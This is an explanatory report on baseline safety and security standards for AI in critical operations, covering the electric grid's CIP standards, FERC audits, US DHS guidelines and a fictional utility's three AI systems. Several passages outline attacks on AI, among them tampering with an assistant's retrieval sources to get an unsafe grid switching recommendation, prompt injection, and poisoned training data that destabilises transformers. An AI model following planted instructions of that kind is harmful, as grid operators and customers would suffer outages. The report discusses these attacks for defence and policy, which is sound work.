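# Safety and security standards for AI in critical operations

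## AI in critical operations and what a baseline standard is

A critical operation is an activity whose failure would quickly harm public safety, health, the economy or an essential service. Examples include balancing supply and demand on a power grid, treating drinking water, settling bank payments, monitoring hospital patients and signalling trains. The organisations that run these activities, called operators, automated parts of them decades ago and now use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast, to advise staff and in some cases to act.

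A baseline standard is the minimum set of requirements that every covered organisation in a sector must meet. Few such standards exist for AI in the systems that run physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies in seven countries, lists this gap among the difficulties that operators face: international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing. The agencies' own guidance is voluntary.

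### Infrastructure, operations and operational technology

The older and more familiar term is critical infrastructure, which a 2001 US statute defines as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health and safety. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), this definition led federal officials to compile lists of assets. The Department of Homeland Security's database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear plants. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered each subway station separately. Policy has since shifted partly towards protecting functions, which means keeping services such as electricity and wastewater treatment running even when some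 equipment fails.

The term "critical operation" follows that later approach, and it suits AI better. Unlike a dam or a substation, a forecasting model is important only because of the activity that relies on it. A model that is vital in a control room could be trivial in a marketing department. American policy recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and private companies own much of the infrastructure in them, so a baseline would bind businesses at least as much as public bodies.

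Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the controller that opens a valve or the screens control-room staff use to watch a substation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also counts transport systems and building automation as OT in its glossary entry *operational technology* (2016). Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, billing and customer records. A fault in OT can injure people, and OT often has strict timing requirements and old equipment that wasn't designed with AI in mind.

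Engineers commonly describe an industrial site using the Purdue Model, a stack of levels with sensors and motors at level 0, controllers and supervisory systems above them, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. According to CISA, predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at the business levels, sometimes on data that the operator has exported from the equipment below. Banks run critical operations with little operational technology (OT) of this kind, which is one reason a baseline for AI cannot cover only industrial control.

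### Three kinds of AI in use

Predictive models are the oldest of the three. They learn patterns from past data and return a number or a category, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, the chance that a pump will fail, or a patient's risk of returning to hospital. CISA describes a fictional case in which a model warns of generator failures 30 days ahead, with the aim of cutting downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. CISA names a modest risk for that case, which is that the company replaces equipment too early. Some modern controllers run small predictive models on the device itself to spot anomalies or balance loads, and an error there can affect the machinery much more directly.

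A language-model assistant answers written questions using a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of its input. The assistant usually also draws on an operator's manuals, incident tickets and procedures. Unlike older control software, it can give different answers to the same question, because developers usually build some randomness into the output, and it can hallucinate, or produce statements that are plausible but false. Because of hallucination, CISA advises that operators should almost certainly keep language models out of safety decisions in operational technology (OT).

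AI agents take actions through software tools. Many contain a language model, as assistants do, so the practical difference is what they are permitted to do. A person can catch an assistant's mistake before acting on it, but an agent may have already acted, for example by sending an order. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a NIST plan for guidance on AI in critical infrastructure, gives agents that respond to cyber incidents on their own as an example of what operators may use.

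American documents have recently begun to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. NIST is adopting it in its communications under an executive order of 29 September 2026, and the term covers ordinary AI work that NIST was already doing.

### How far adoption has gone

The best recent figures on AI use come from finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British financial firms, have surveyed firms about AI four times, most recently in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% reported using AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The trend is less certain than these figures suggest because the respondents and questions changed between surveys, according to Legal 500's *AI In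 Financial Services* (2026), which adds that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that answered in full.

Among those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents. Most of the agents recommend actions and leave people to decide and carry them out. Lewis Silkin reports that only 2% of respondents had agents with broad autonomy, which is about two firms if the base is again 105. Outside companies supplied 53% of the highest-stakes systems. Both authorities have an interest in the results because they use them to shape their supervision, and firms answering their own supervisor have some reason to sound careful.

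Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. It found that 30% were using AI agents and another 25% were piloting them, according to *代理型AI席捲金融業！* ("Agentic AI sweeps the financial industry!") on the news site HK01. The gap from the British figure of 80% may reflect who answered and what each regulator counts as an agent as much as any real difference in practice.

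Hospital figures are older, dating from 2024. ASTP/ONC, the office for health technology policy in the US health department, reports that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic record systems that year, up from 66% in 2023. The office promotes digital health records, and its data come from a survey by the American Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade body, so neither is disinterested. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* puts the share at 86% for hospitals that belong to a larger system and 37% for independent ones, and adds that 80% of hospitals used models from the company that sold them their record system. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals had generative AI, the kind that writes text, in their record systems in 2024. A further 24.7%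 planned to add it within a year, so the present share is probably much higher.

The evidence for electricity is thinner. National Grid Partners surveyed 134 innovation leaders at US utilities between May and July 2026 and found that 78% were deploying at least one AI application to manage demand for grid connections from data centres and other large customers. This is planning work rather than control-room operation. In the same survey, 84% of organisations took more than a year to move a project from pilot to full use. National Grid Partners is the venture arm of an energy company and invests in AI start-ups, so it has a reason to favour a high adoption figure.

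A British survey of 600 security staff in infrastructure organisations found 36% using AI to automate their response to cyber incidents, according to Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report*. Bridewell, which commissioned the survey, sells security services. The figure concerns defending computers and is little evidence of how much AI is used to run the services themselves.

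The claim that AI now influences equipment directly rests mainly on testimony. *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) describes grids and factories moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, the cycle in which a system measures a physical process and adjusts it. Lee also writes that some companies are exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms. He heads Dragos, which sells OT security, so he is well placed to see such projects but could also profit from concern about them. He gives no count, and none of the surveys above measures how many utilities let AI influence their equipment. A baseline written today would therefore apply mostly to systems that forecast and advise, many of them bought from outside companies. It would also apply to agents, which are spreading quickly under close human control.

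### Safety and security

A system can do harm through its own error, which is a safety problem, or because someone makes it fail, which is a security problem. CISA defines the terms slightly differently, reserving "safety" for physical harm from equipment and using "security" for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Sorting by cause has the advantage of also working for a bank, where a bad model can hurt people without any machinery.

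*SoK* (2026), by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a hypothetical case that shows why a baseline needs to cover both safety and security. A company that runs transmission lines buys an AI assistant to help its staff diagnose incidents and plan maintenance. The assistant looks things up in manuals, tickets and notes on the grid's layout, and an attacker tampers with one of these sources. During a busy shift, the assistant recommends a switching action that looks procedurally correct but is unsafe. A tired staff member with too many alarms and too little time accepts it, and the strain spreads to neighbouring systems.

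The assistant could also hallucinate the same recommendation from genuine manuals, without any attacker. The two events would look identical on the control-room screen, but preventing them takes different measures. Checking each document's source and whether anyone has altered it would stop the tampering but not the hallucination. Testing the assistant on genuine documents before use might expose a tendency to invent switching steps, but it would not detect a manual that someone altered the following month. An operator that met only a security standard, or only a safety standard, would therefore remain exposed to one of the two failures.

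CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or voltage reading, which helps in both cases. Relying on that alone is risky, because a person in the scenario reviewed the recommendation and let it through. Investigators would then need records from the equipment to tell an attack from a malfunction, and Lee reports that too many industrial organisations do not collect them.

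### How a baseline differs from a framework, a certificate and a law

A requirement that an operator keep an up-to-date list of its AI systems could appear in a risk-management framework, a certification scheme, a baseline or a statute. The operator's position would be different in each.

A risk-management framework sets out a process for finding risks, judging them and deciding what to do. The best-known American example for AI is NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023 and now being revised. Two water companies could both follow it faithfully and end up with different protections, because each weighs its own risks. Listing AI systems would be a sensible step in the process. NIST's planned guidance for critical infrastructure keeps to this model. Sheh and Stanley describe practices for operators "to consider".

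In a certification scheme, such as Britain's Cyber Essentials, a certifying body checks an organisation against fixed criteria and issues a certificate. Customers can ask to see the certificate, but companies don't have to apply for one unless a contract or a law requires it. Computer Weekly reports that 54% of infrastructure organisations in the Bridewell survey said they complied with Cyber Essentials.

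A baseline is a minimum set of requirements that every covered organisation must meet, even if its own assessment finds them unnecessary. A standard can set more than one baseline. Industrial Cyber's *New NIST SP 800-82r3 document published focusing on expansion in scope* explains that NIST's guide to operational technology (OT) security contains separate baselines for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact.

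A baseline is only advice unless the law obliges operators to meet it, gives an authority the power to enforce it and sets a penalty for failing to comply. Legislators can write the requirements into a statute or give a regulator the power to approve technical standards, which is broadly how the North American electric grid came to have mandatory security standards. CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure* (2025) offer operators a "baseline" of protections for IT and OT, but they are voluntary and CISA does not intend them as a complete set of controls, according to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog. When CISA introduced the earlier edition, *Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, it said that it had no plans to audit anyone.

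### An example: a mid-sized electric utility

A fictional utility makes the requirements easier to test. It delivers electricity to a few hundred thousand customers and uses three AI systems.

| System | What it does | Who built and runs it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load-forecasting model | Predicts demand for each hour of the next day | The utility's own planners | Nothing directly; planners arrange supply from its forecast |
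| Alarm assistant | Ranks control-room alarms and explains each in a sentence | A supplier built it on another company's language model; the utility runs it | The order in which staff see alarms |
| Maintenance agent | Reads equipment data, opens work orders and proposes new equipment settings | A supplier hosts it on its own servers | Work orders directly; settings only after an engineer approves |

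A supplier is a company that sells or hosts a product containing AI. The model developer is the company that trained the underlying model, and it may be a different firm that has no contract with the utility.

The forecasting model could fail through drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when conditions no longer match the training data. For example, if a data centre opened and thousands of households bought electric cars, a model trained on earlier years would underestimate the evening peak by a little more each month. On the first very cold evening, the utility would have arranged too little power and would have to buy more at emergency prices or disconnect customers.

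The alarm assistant could hallucinate during a storm, when hundreds of alarms arrive within minutes. It might place a warning about an overheating transformer near the bottom of the list, with the invented explanation that a crew is testing the sensor. Staff working down from the top would then reach the warning too late.

Suppose the supplier's records are wrong about one type of protective relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a fault. The maintenance agent proposes the same wrong setting for forty relays in one batch. An engineer who has approved hundreds of good proposals approves this one too, and the next fault blacks out a much larger area than it should. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. The approval step keeps this agent just short of directly influencing control, but only as long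 as the engineer actually checks each proposal.

All three failures are errors, but an attacker could cause the same outcomes deliberately, for instance by corrupting the data a model learns from (data poisoning) or hiding instructions in text it reads (prompt injection).

A baseline for this utility would need a rule for which of the three systems it covers, an inventory of those systems, security and safety requirements for each, and a duty to report serious incidents. The safety requirements would include a manual fallback, meaning a tested ability to keep the service running with the AI switched off. Suppliers and model developers would have to take on some duties, because the utility controls neither the agent's servers nor the model inside the alarm assistant.

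## The electric grid's mandatory security standards

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards already set mandatory minimum security requirements for the computers that run North America's electric grid. They contain most of the elements the fictional utility would need for its AI. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, oversees the drafting of the standards, and a federal regulator approves them. They cover the bulk power system, meaning large power stations and the high-voltage network, but not most of the local wires that reach homes.

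The grid's mandatory security standards deal with intruders, sabotage and careless access. They do not limit how often a forecasting model may be wrong or require a utility to test whether its alarm assistant hallucinates. They are a useful template for the security half of an AI baseline and the legal framework around it, but much less useful for the safety half.

### From voluntary rules to federal law

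Utilities founded NERC in 1968, three years after a large blackout in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and for decades they followed its operating rules voluntarily. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and shut down. The local utility's alarm software had failed without its control-room staff noticing, so they didn't react in time, and the outage spread to about 50 million people. A joint US–Canadian task force found no evidence of sabotage, but it found that the utility had broken several of NERC's voluntary rules. Its first recommendation was to make such rules mandatory, with penalties.

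Congress made NERC's standards enforceable through the Energy Policy Act of 2005, as POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* recounts. The act gave new powers to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity. National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026) quotes the statute as giving FERC authority over "all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system". A company that only sells software to a utility is none of these, so FERC can influence an AI supplier only through the utility's obligations.

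On 18 January 2008, FERC approved the first eight CIP standards in Order No. 706 and told NERC to remove wording that let operators use "reasonable business judgment" when they complied. The change made the standards a baseline, because operators could no longer decide that a requirement was not worth its cost. They could still ask for an exception where old equipment made compliance technically impossible.

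The first version left each operator to identify its own critical assets, and a 2009 NERC survey found that many had identified none. Electricity Forum's *New cybersecurity standard a step closer* explains that all the other standards relied on this list of assets. An operator with an empty list therefore had very little to do. NERC then wrote fixed criteria. FERC approved Version 5 in November 2013, and it took effect in July 2016. It sorts systems into high, medium and low impact categories.

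### What the standards require

The standards apply to groups of computers and devices whose loss or misuse could affect the bulk power system within 15 minutes. NERC calls them BES Cyber Systems, after the Bulk Electric System. Systems at the largest control centres are high impact. Those at many other control centres, large power stations and major substations are medium impact, and everything else within the standards' scope is low impact.

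| Standard | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| CIP-002 | Identify the systems within scope and assign each an impact category |
| CIP-003 | Adopt security policies, name a responsible senior manager and apply a short list of protections to low-impact systems |
| CIP-004 | Train staff, check their backgrounds, and approve, review and remove their access |
| CIP-005 | Put systems behind a controlled network boundary and secure remote access |
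| CIP-006 | Control who can physically reach the systems |
| CIP-007 | Manage patches, malicious software, passwords, open network ports and security logs |
| CIP-008 | Keep and test an incident response plan, and report qualifying incidents |
| CIP-009 | Keep and test plans for recovering systems, including backups |
| CIP-010 | Record each system's configuration, authorise changes and look for vulnerabilities |
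| CIP-011 | Protect sensitive information about the systems, including when equipment leaves service |
| CIP-012 | Protect operating data that travels between control centres |
| CIP-013 | Address security risks when buying equipment, software and services |
| CIP-014 | Assess and physically protect the most critical substations and their control centres |
| CIP-015 | Monitor traffic inside protected networks for signs of an intruder |

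FERC describes the standards as results-based because they leave the choice of technology and method to the operator. Many of them do set time limits, however. CIP-007, for example, requires operators to evaluate new security patches at least every 35 days, but they may choose how.

### From proposal to penalty

Anyone can ask NERC for a new standard by submitting a standard authorization request, which describes the problem and the proposed scope of the work. NERC then decides how urgent the project is. According to NERC's *Standards Prioritization* (2025), a high-priority project may have a firm timeline, while a medium-priority project has no firm timeline but must make steady progress. A drafting team, usually made up mostly of industry specialists, writes the text, publishes it for comment and revises it.

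The industry votes on the draft. NERC divides the voters into segments, such as transmission owners, generators and large customers, and weights the votes so that a segment with many voters cannot outvote the rest. Under its long-standing procedure, a draft needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass. NERC's board then decides whether to adopt the draft and, if it does, submits it to FERC.

As of October 2026, a set of standards for data centres and cryptocurrency mines had passed the final industry ballot but still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*).

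FERC can approve a standard, return it, or order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but it cannot write the text. Utilities therefore have great influence over the rules that bind them. This arrangement brings in people who know the equipment, but it also gives the industry a chance to weaken or delay requirements it dislikes.

Once a standard is in force, NERC relies on six regional entities to check compliance. They audit operators with the largest roles about every three years and others according to risk. Operators also report their own violations, which can count in their favour. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* explains that, under its sanction guidelines, NERC considers whether an operator reported the violation itself, cooperated, had a compliance programme and has a good record. Attempts to conceal a violation count against the operator.

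For a serious violation, the regional entity proposes a penalty or negotiates a settlement, and NERC files the result with FERC, which can review it. The inflation-adjusted maximum penalty is more than $1.5 million per violation per day. Regional entities commonly close minor cases without a fine once the operator fixes the problem.

FERC also leads a few audits of its own each year. Its staff request data, visit sites, interview personnel at several levels and watch how equipment operates, according to *FERC's 2025 Lessons Learned* by Industrial Defender, which sells compliance software to utilities.

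### One requirement from text to evidence

Suppose the fictional utility's control centre has medium-impact systems that its staff can reach over a network. CIP-004 requires the utility to verify, at least once each calendar quarter, that everyone with active access has an authorisation record. The check is meant to find people who no longer need their access or were never approved for it.

NERC attaches a "measure" to each requirement, with examples of acceptable evidence. For the quarterly check, the evidence could be a dated comparison between a list of approvals from the system where managers approve access and a list of accounts generated from the computers themselves. Every account should match an approval.

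An auditor would choose some quarters from the audit period and ask for both lists, the date of the comparison and a record of what the utility did about mismatches. The auditor might also pick several names and trace each one to the manager who approved that person's access. If an engineer's account had existed since February without an approval, and the utility's April check had missed it, the utility would have to explain why and correct both the account and the process.

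The utility could also be found in violation even if every account was legitimate. If an employee compared the lists in April but saved no record, the auditor would have no proof that the check took place.

### The record so far

FERC's orders and NERC's implementation plans show how long a requirement can take to reach operators.

| Requirement | FERC orders NERC to write it | FERC approves it | First compliance date | Total time |
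|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical protection of key substations (CIP-014) | March 2014 | November 2014 | October 2015 | 1 year 7 months |
| Supply-chain security (CIP-013) | July 2016 | October 2018 | October 2020 | 4 years 3 months |
| Monitoring inside networks (CIP-015) | January 2023 | June 2025 | October 2028 | 5 years 9 months |

After a gun attack on a Californian substation in 2013, FERC gave NERC only 90 days to propose CIP-014. For CIP-015, more than half of the total wait is time for operators to buy and install monitoring equipment after FERC's approval. Faster drafting would not shorten that period.

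The best-known penalty is a $10 million settlement that NERC filed in January 2019, at the time the largest under the CIP standards. It covered 127 violations, of which the regional entities judged 13 a serious risk to the grid, 62 a moderate risk and 52 a minimal one. They blamed a lack of management engagement and poor communication between business units, among other causes. NERC withheld the company's name from the public filing. The fine averaged about $79,000 per violation, far below the legal maximum for a single day, so fixing the violations and coming under closer supervision may well matter more to a large utility than the fine.

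The published audit findings are mildly reassuring. In 2019, FERC's staff found that most of the protections they examined met the requirements (Randolph, 2019, *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission staff issue report*). FERC reported the same for 2023 and 2024, each time adding that potential violations and security risks remained. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) and Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* describe similar conclusions for the next two years. The findings are nearly impossible to compare over time because "most" could mean 55% or 95% and FERC audits different companies each year.

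Complying with the standards does not guarantee security, and the evidence that they have made the grid more secure is indirect. In NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), a review of gaps in the standards, NERC and its regional entities scored how well existing measures control 22 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Network-based attacks scored 3.43 and phishing 3.29, while electric-vehicle chargers, which the standards do not cover, scored 1.43.

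This pattern is consistent with mandatory rules helping, but it is weak evidence because coverage by the CIP standards was itself one of the factors that raised a score. NERC also acknowledges that it often had no objective data on how mature the industry's protections are, so after almost two decades of mandatory rules, it had to rely partly on professional judgement to assess how well they work.

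### Criticisms and replies

Utility staff have long complained that the standards reward paperwork more than security. Auditors arrive months or years after the event and can confirm only what left a record, so they cannot confirm the April check, for which no record was saved. Assembling screenshots for an audit also takes time that staff could spend looking for intruders.

FERC responds that it wants proof of real practice. According to GRC Report's *Federal Review Finds Strengths & Weak Spots in Utility Cybersecurity Programs*, FERC used its 2025 audits to warn that a written policy is not enough and that a control has to work the same way every time. Some of the paperwork also helps security directly. NERC points out that monitoring tools produce floods of ambiguous alerts without an accurate list of equipment and network connections. The complaint about paperwork is stronger when a utility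 did the work but lost the proof, although without that proof an outsider can't tell the utility from one that did nothing.

The slow pace of revising the standards is harder to defend. In March 2026, FERC's *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved changes to 11 standards to accommodate virtualization, which lets one physical machine run several separate virtual computers. NERC began the project, numbered 2016-02, in 2016, when virtualization was already common in office computing. At that pace, a standard that named particular kinds of AI model could be obsolete long before it took effect.

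The process can move faster when FERC sets a deadline. On 16 July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to submit standards for data centres and similar facilities by the end of the year, according to POWER, and the industry had completed its final ballot by mid-October. NERC had already been studying the problem since 2024, however. Industry voting and long implementation periods also have a benefit, because a rushed requirement could make a utility install something that interferes with its control equipment. NERC ranked "regulatory lag" last among 22 risks. It was assessing its own process, but the utilities it surveyed also ranked the risk near the bottom.

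A third complaint concerns small facilities. FERC notes that most BES Cyber Systems are low impact and therefore have fewer requirements. This was originally sensible because losing one small plant rarely threatens the wider grid, and its owner may have no security staff. But that reasoning fails when an attacker can reach many small plants at once, perhaps through a maintenance company that serves all of them.

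The latest audits found a version of this problem. According to Ampyx Cyber, affiliates and outside companies were controlling generation for several operators from a single point. The combined generation met the criteria for medium impact, but each operator had rated itself low. In other cases, the owners of new solar, wind or battery plants had not assessed them under the CIP standards at all. One company ran above the threshold for more than a year before registering with NERC. Ampyx Cyber advises utilities on compliance and so benefits when they worry about audits, but it is summarising findings by federal staff.

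NERC and FERC have responded with more requirements for low-impact systems. Reliamag's *NERC CIP Compliance Guide for Electric Utilities* reports that one version of CIP-003, with rules on suppliers' remote access, became enforceable on 1 April 2026. FERC had already approved the next major change in its *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026). The new version adds password protections for remote users and a duty to detect intrusions, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. The review that prompted these additions dates from October 2022, about three and a half years before FERC approved them.

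Cloud computing, which a supplier provides from its own data centres, fits the standards badly. They were written for operators that can list their devices, draw a boundary around them and show auditors who is allowed into the room. A utility that rents computing power may not know which machine is running its software, and it cannot give an auditor access to the supplier's building. In a hypothetical case from the risk descriptions that NERC sent to the industry, a utility cancels a cloud security service while it waits for guidance, and an intruder then remains in its networks for more than 200 days.

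NERC is considering a separate set of "100-series" standards for cloud and other outside services. According to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), they would run alongside the current standards and allow more flexibility. As of July 2026, the drafting team was meeting in person every month and had invited informal comments until 21 August (Buchanan, *CIP Roadmap* slides, 2026). The project began in 2023 and has not yet produced an enforceable standard. Caution is partly justified, because a failure at one cloud company could affect many utilities at once.

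### What NERC's Roadmap found

NERC wrote the Roadmap to judge whether the CIP standards still give the grid adequate baseline protection. NERC staff and specialists from the six regional entities began with 34 risks, asked the industry to rank them in July 2025, and kept 22 for detailed scoring. Supply-chain compromise ranked first, followed by physical attacks, phishing, insiders and ransomware. There were only 88 responses, and Buchanan reports that 43 indicated fatigue with the number of risks. The top of the ranking is therefore more credible than the order near the bottom.

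NERC concludes that most operational technology used to generate, transmit and balance electricity is now outside the medium and high categories. The share of equipment with the strongest protection has been falling for the past decade. New solar, wind and battery plants are a large part of the reason, because many are small and suppliers often monitor or control them remotely. Some plants that NERC recently began to register are too small for the CIP standards to apply.

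The Roadmap describes three broad weaknesses. The standards require multi-factor authentication, in which a remote user must give a second proof of identity as well as a password, for medium- and high-impact systems but not for low-impact ones. Basic practices such as keeping equipment lists and installing patches are inconsistent where no rule requires them. CIP-012 protects data only between control centres, so readings and commands that travel between a power station and its control centre over a telephone company's network may be unencrypted. NERC considers this last gap urgent because state-sponsored hackers have broken into telecommunications companies in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon.

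NERC recommended working on new requirements to address the authentication and encryption gaps and giving the cloud project higher priority. It deferred broader changes for low-impact systems until after further study, and it warned against adding compliance duties indiscriminately. By July 2026 the work had started but had not changed any standard. NERC asked for volunteers for the authentication project on 9 March and held the first meeting on 8 May, and the encryption study began in June, according to Buchanan.

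Buchanan lists AI among the emerging risks against which NERC had to evaluate the standards. However, none of the resulting recommendations deals specifically with AI, and NERC does not list AI among the subjects it proposes to keep monitoring.

### NERC, FERC and artificial intelligence

As a practitioner's post on Energy Central notes, the CIP standards contain nothing for or against AI because the industry wrote almost all of them before generative AI mattered. They still apply to a computer that runs an AI model. If the fictional utility's alarm assistant ran inside its control centre's protected network, the utility would have to control access to the server, patch it and log activity on it, but would not have to show that the assistant ranked alarms correctly.

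Attacks on AI tools ranked 21st out of 22 in the Roadmap's final ranking. NERC illustrated the risk with an AI system that monitors voltage. In the example, an attacker corrupts the system's training data, causing it to repeatedly change the settings of several transformers. The resulting instability forces a utility to disconnect customers. NERC scored the potential impact at 3.33 out of 5, higher than for electric-vehicle chargers and the same as for poor security at low-impact facilities. AI ranked near the bottom because NERC gave it a likelihood score of only 2.25.

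The assessment's method partly explains that low likelihood. One of the four likelihood criteria was historical precedent, and a risk with no known precedent received the minimum score. Risks from a technology that utilities have only begun to use will always score low on that criterion. The assessment also considered only deliberate attacks, so it would not have counted a model that gave dangerous advice by mistake. The ranking is reasonable evidence that attacks on grid AI were not a leading problem in 2025, but it is a poor guide to how much protection future systems will need.

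NERC's other work on AI has been advisory, including a white paper on AI in real-time operations. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, its response to the US Department of Energy, focuses on how AI could help keep the grid reliable. NERC is also a founding member of SAFERai.power, a project by the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organisation. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, the project will produce risk scenarios, templates for evidence and a free assessment toolkit. These could supply material for a later standard. The members include Microsoft and NVIDIA, which sell AI products, and utilities that want to use them.

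FERC came closer to a regulatory position on 13 October 2026, when its staff published findings from that year's audits. One of the three lessons concerned AI tools, which FERC now also calls "super intelligence". Auditors found these tools increasingly embedded in networks covered by the CIP standards. According to Ampyx Cyber, utilities generally had the tools under control but managed the tools' access differently. FERC's staff linked the lesson to the parts of CIP-004 that govern access to systems and to sensitive information about them.

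The quarterly access check shows why practice varies. The utility must confirm that each *individual* with access has an authorisation record. Its maintenance agent is not an individual, but needs an account to read equipment data. The utility could record the agent as if it were an employee, record the engineer responsible for it, or treat it as ordinary software. The agent might also be able to search many more files than the engineer it works for has permission to see. CIP-004 has no rule written for this situation, and FERC's staff reports do not create one. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) includes the usual notice that staff views do not bind the commission.

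Model updates can also bypass the standards' change controls. Under CIP-010, an operator records items such as software versions and open network ports, then authorises any change to them. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a supplier can change a tool's behaviour by updating its model, without altering anything in that record. If the company that hosts the fictional maintenance agent replaced the agent's model overnight, the agent might propose different relay settings the next morning, even though no file on the utility's computers had changed and no engineer had received a change request.

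Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* asks which updates should make a utility reconsider a tool's access approval or impact category. Permission to apply settings without an engineer's approval clearly should, since the agent could then affect the grid directly, while a correction to the wording of its messages presumably should not. A new model with the same permissions is the difficult case. For that case, a baseline could require suppliers to announce model changes and operators to repeat a short set of tests. Mondaq says that operators may struggle to meet the existing rules on access and change management when suppliers update models frequently, and that the penalty for a violation caused by an AI system's decision remains an open question.

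As of August 2026, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq. Only Arizona's commission had opened a formal examination, asking electric, gas and water utilities about AI in forecasting, procurement and planning.

FERC's strongest action related to AI concerns the electricity that AI companies consume. Data centres can change their demand almost instantly, and POWER reports that large ones in Virginia and Texas have amplified disturbances on the grid. The standards that passed the October ballot would apply to computing facilities that draw at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more, according to Walton. FERC has also told NERC to propose criteria for registering such facilities, which could make their owners directly accountable for reliability. A company that trains AI models could therefore come under NERC's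 rules because of its data centre's power use, but a utility would remain responsible for any of that company's models it runs in its control room.

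## Baselines governments have issued for AI in critical operations

For critical operations outside the electric grid, the United States, the European Union and South Korea have produced measures specifically about AI. Australia and Britain rely mainly on general security laws, which apply to an operator's computers whether or not they run AI. As of early December 2026, South Korea is the only one of the five with binding AI duties in force that specifically cover fields such as energy, drinking water and health care, and it has suspended fines for at least the first year.

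### The American guidelines of 2024

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to write AI guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. DHS adopted them on 26 April 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted DHS's Safety and Security Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators*. In its announcement, DHS (2024) grouped the risks into three categories: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design or installation.

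The last category covers the safety problems that the grid's standards leave out. According to IBM's *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure*, common failures include brittleness and inscrutability. A brittle system works well until conditions differ from those in its training data, as they do for the fictional utility's forecasting model when a data centre opens nearby. Staff cannot work out why an inscrutable system produced a particular result.

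The guidelines follow the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework: govern, map, measure and manage. The utility would first decide who is responsible for its AI, then work out where it uses AI and what depends on those systems. It would test and track the risks and deal with the worst ones first. The guidelines set no maximum error rate and no deadlines, so the utility could follow them and still decide for itself how often its alarm assistant may be wrong.

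Biden's order also gave White House officials 240 days from the guidelines' completion to coordinate federal agencies' steps towards making all or part of the guidelines mandatory. That period ended in late December 2024. No agency had turned the guidelines into a binding rule by 20 January 2025, when President Trump took office and revoked the order.

DHS published a second document, the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, with its AI Safety and Security Board on 14 November 2024, according to Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024). The framework divides responsibilities among cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector. It gives each group recommendations in up to five areas, which according to InformationWeek's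 *DHS Releases Secure AI Framework for Critical Infrastructure* (2024) include securing computing environments and designing models responsibly.

The framework suits the utility better than the April guidelines because it also addresses companies that the utility cannot control. It advises developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses, and cloud providers to control access and watch for unusual activity. It also advises operators to monitor how AI performs in real use and share the results with developers. If the alarm assistant began to rank storm alarms badly, the utility would tell the supplier, and the supplier and model developer would have some responsibility to investigate. But Federal News Network's *DHS unveils 'practical' AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reports that Alejandro Mayorkas, then the homeland security secretary, left companies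 to decide whether to adopt the framework.

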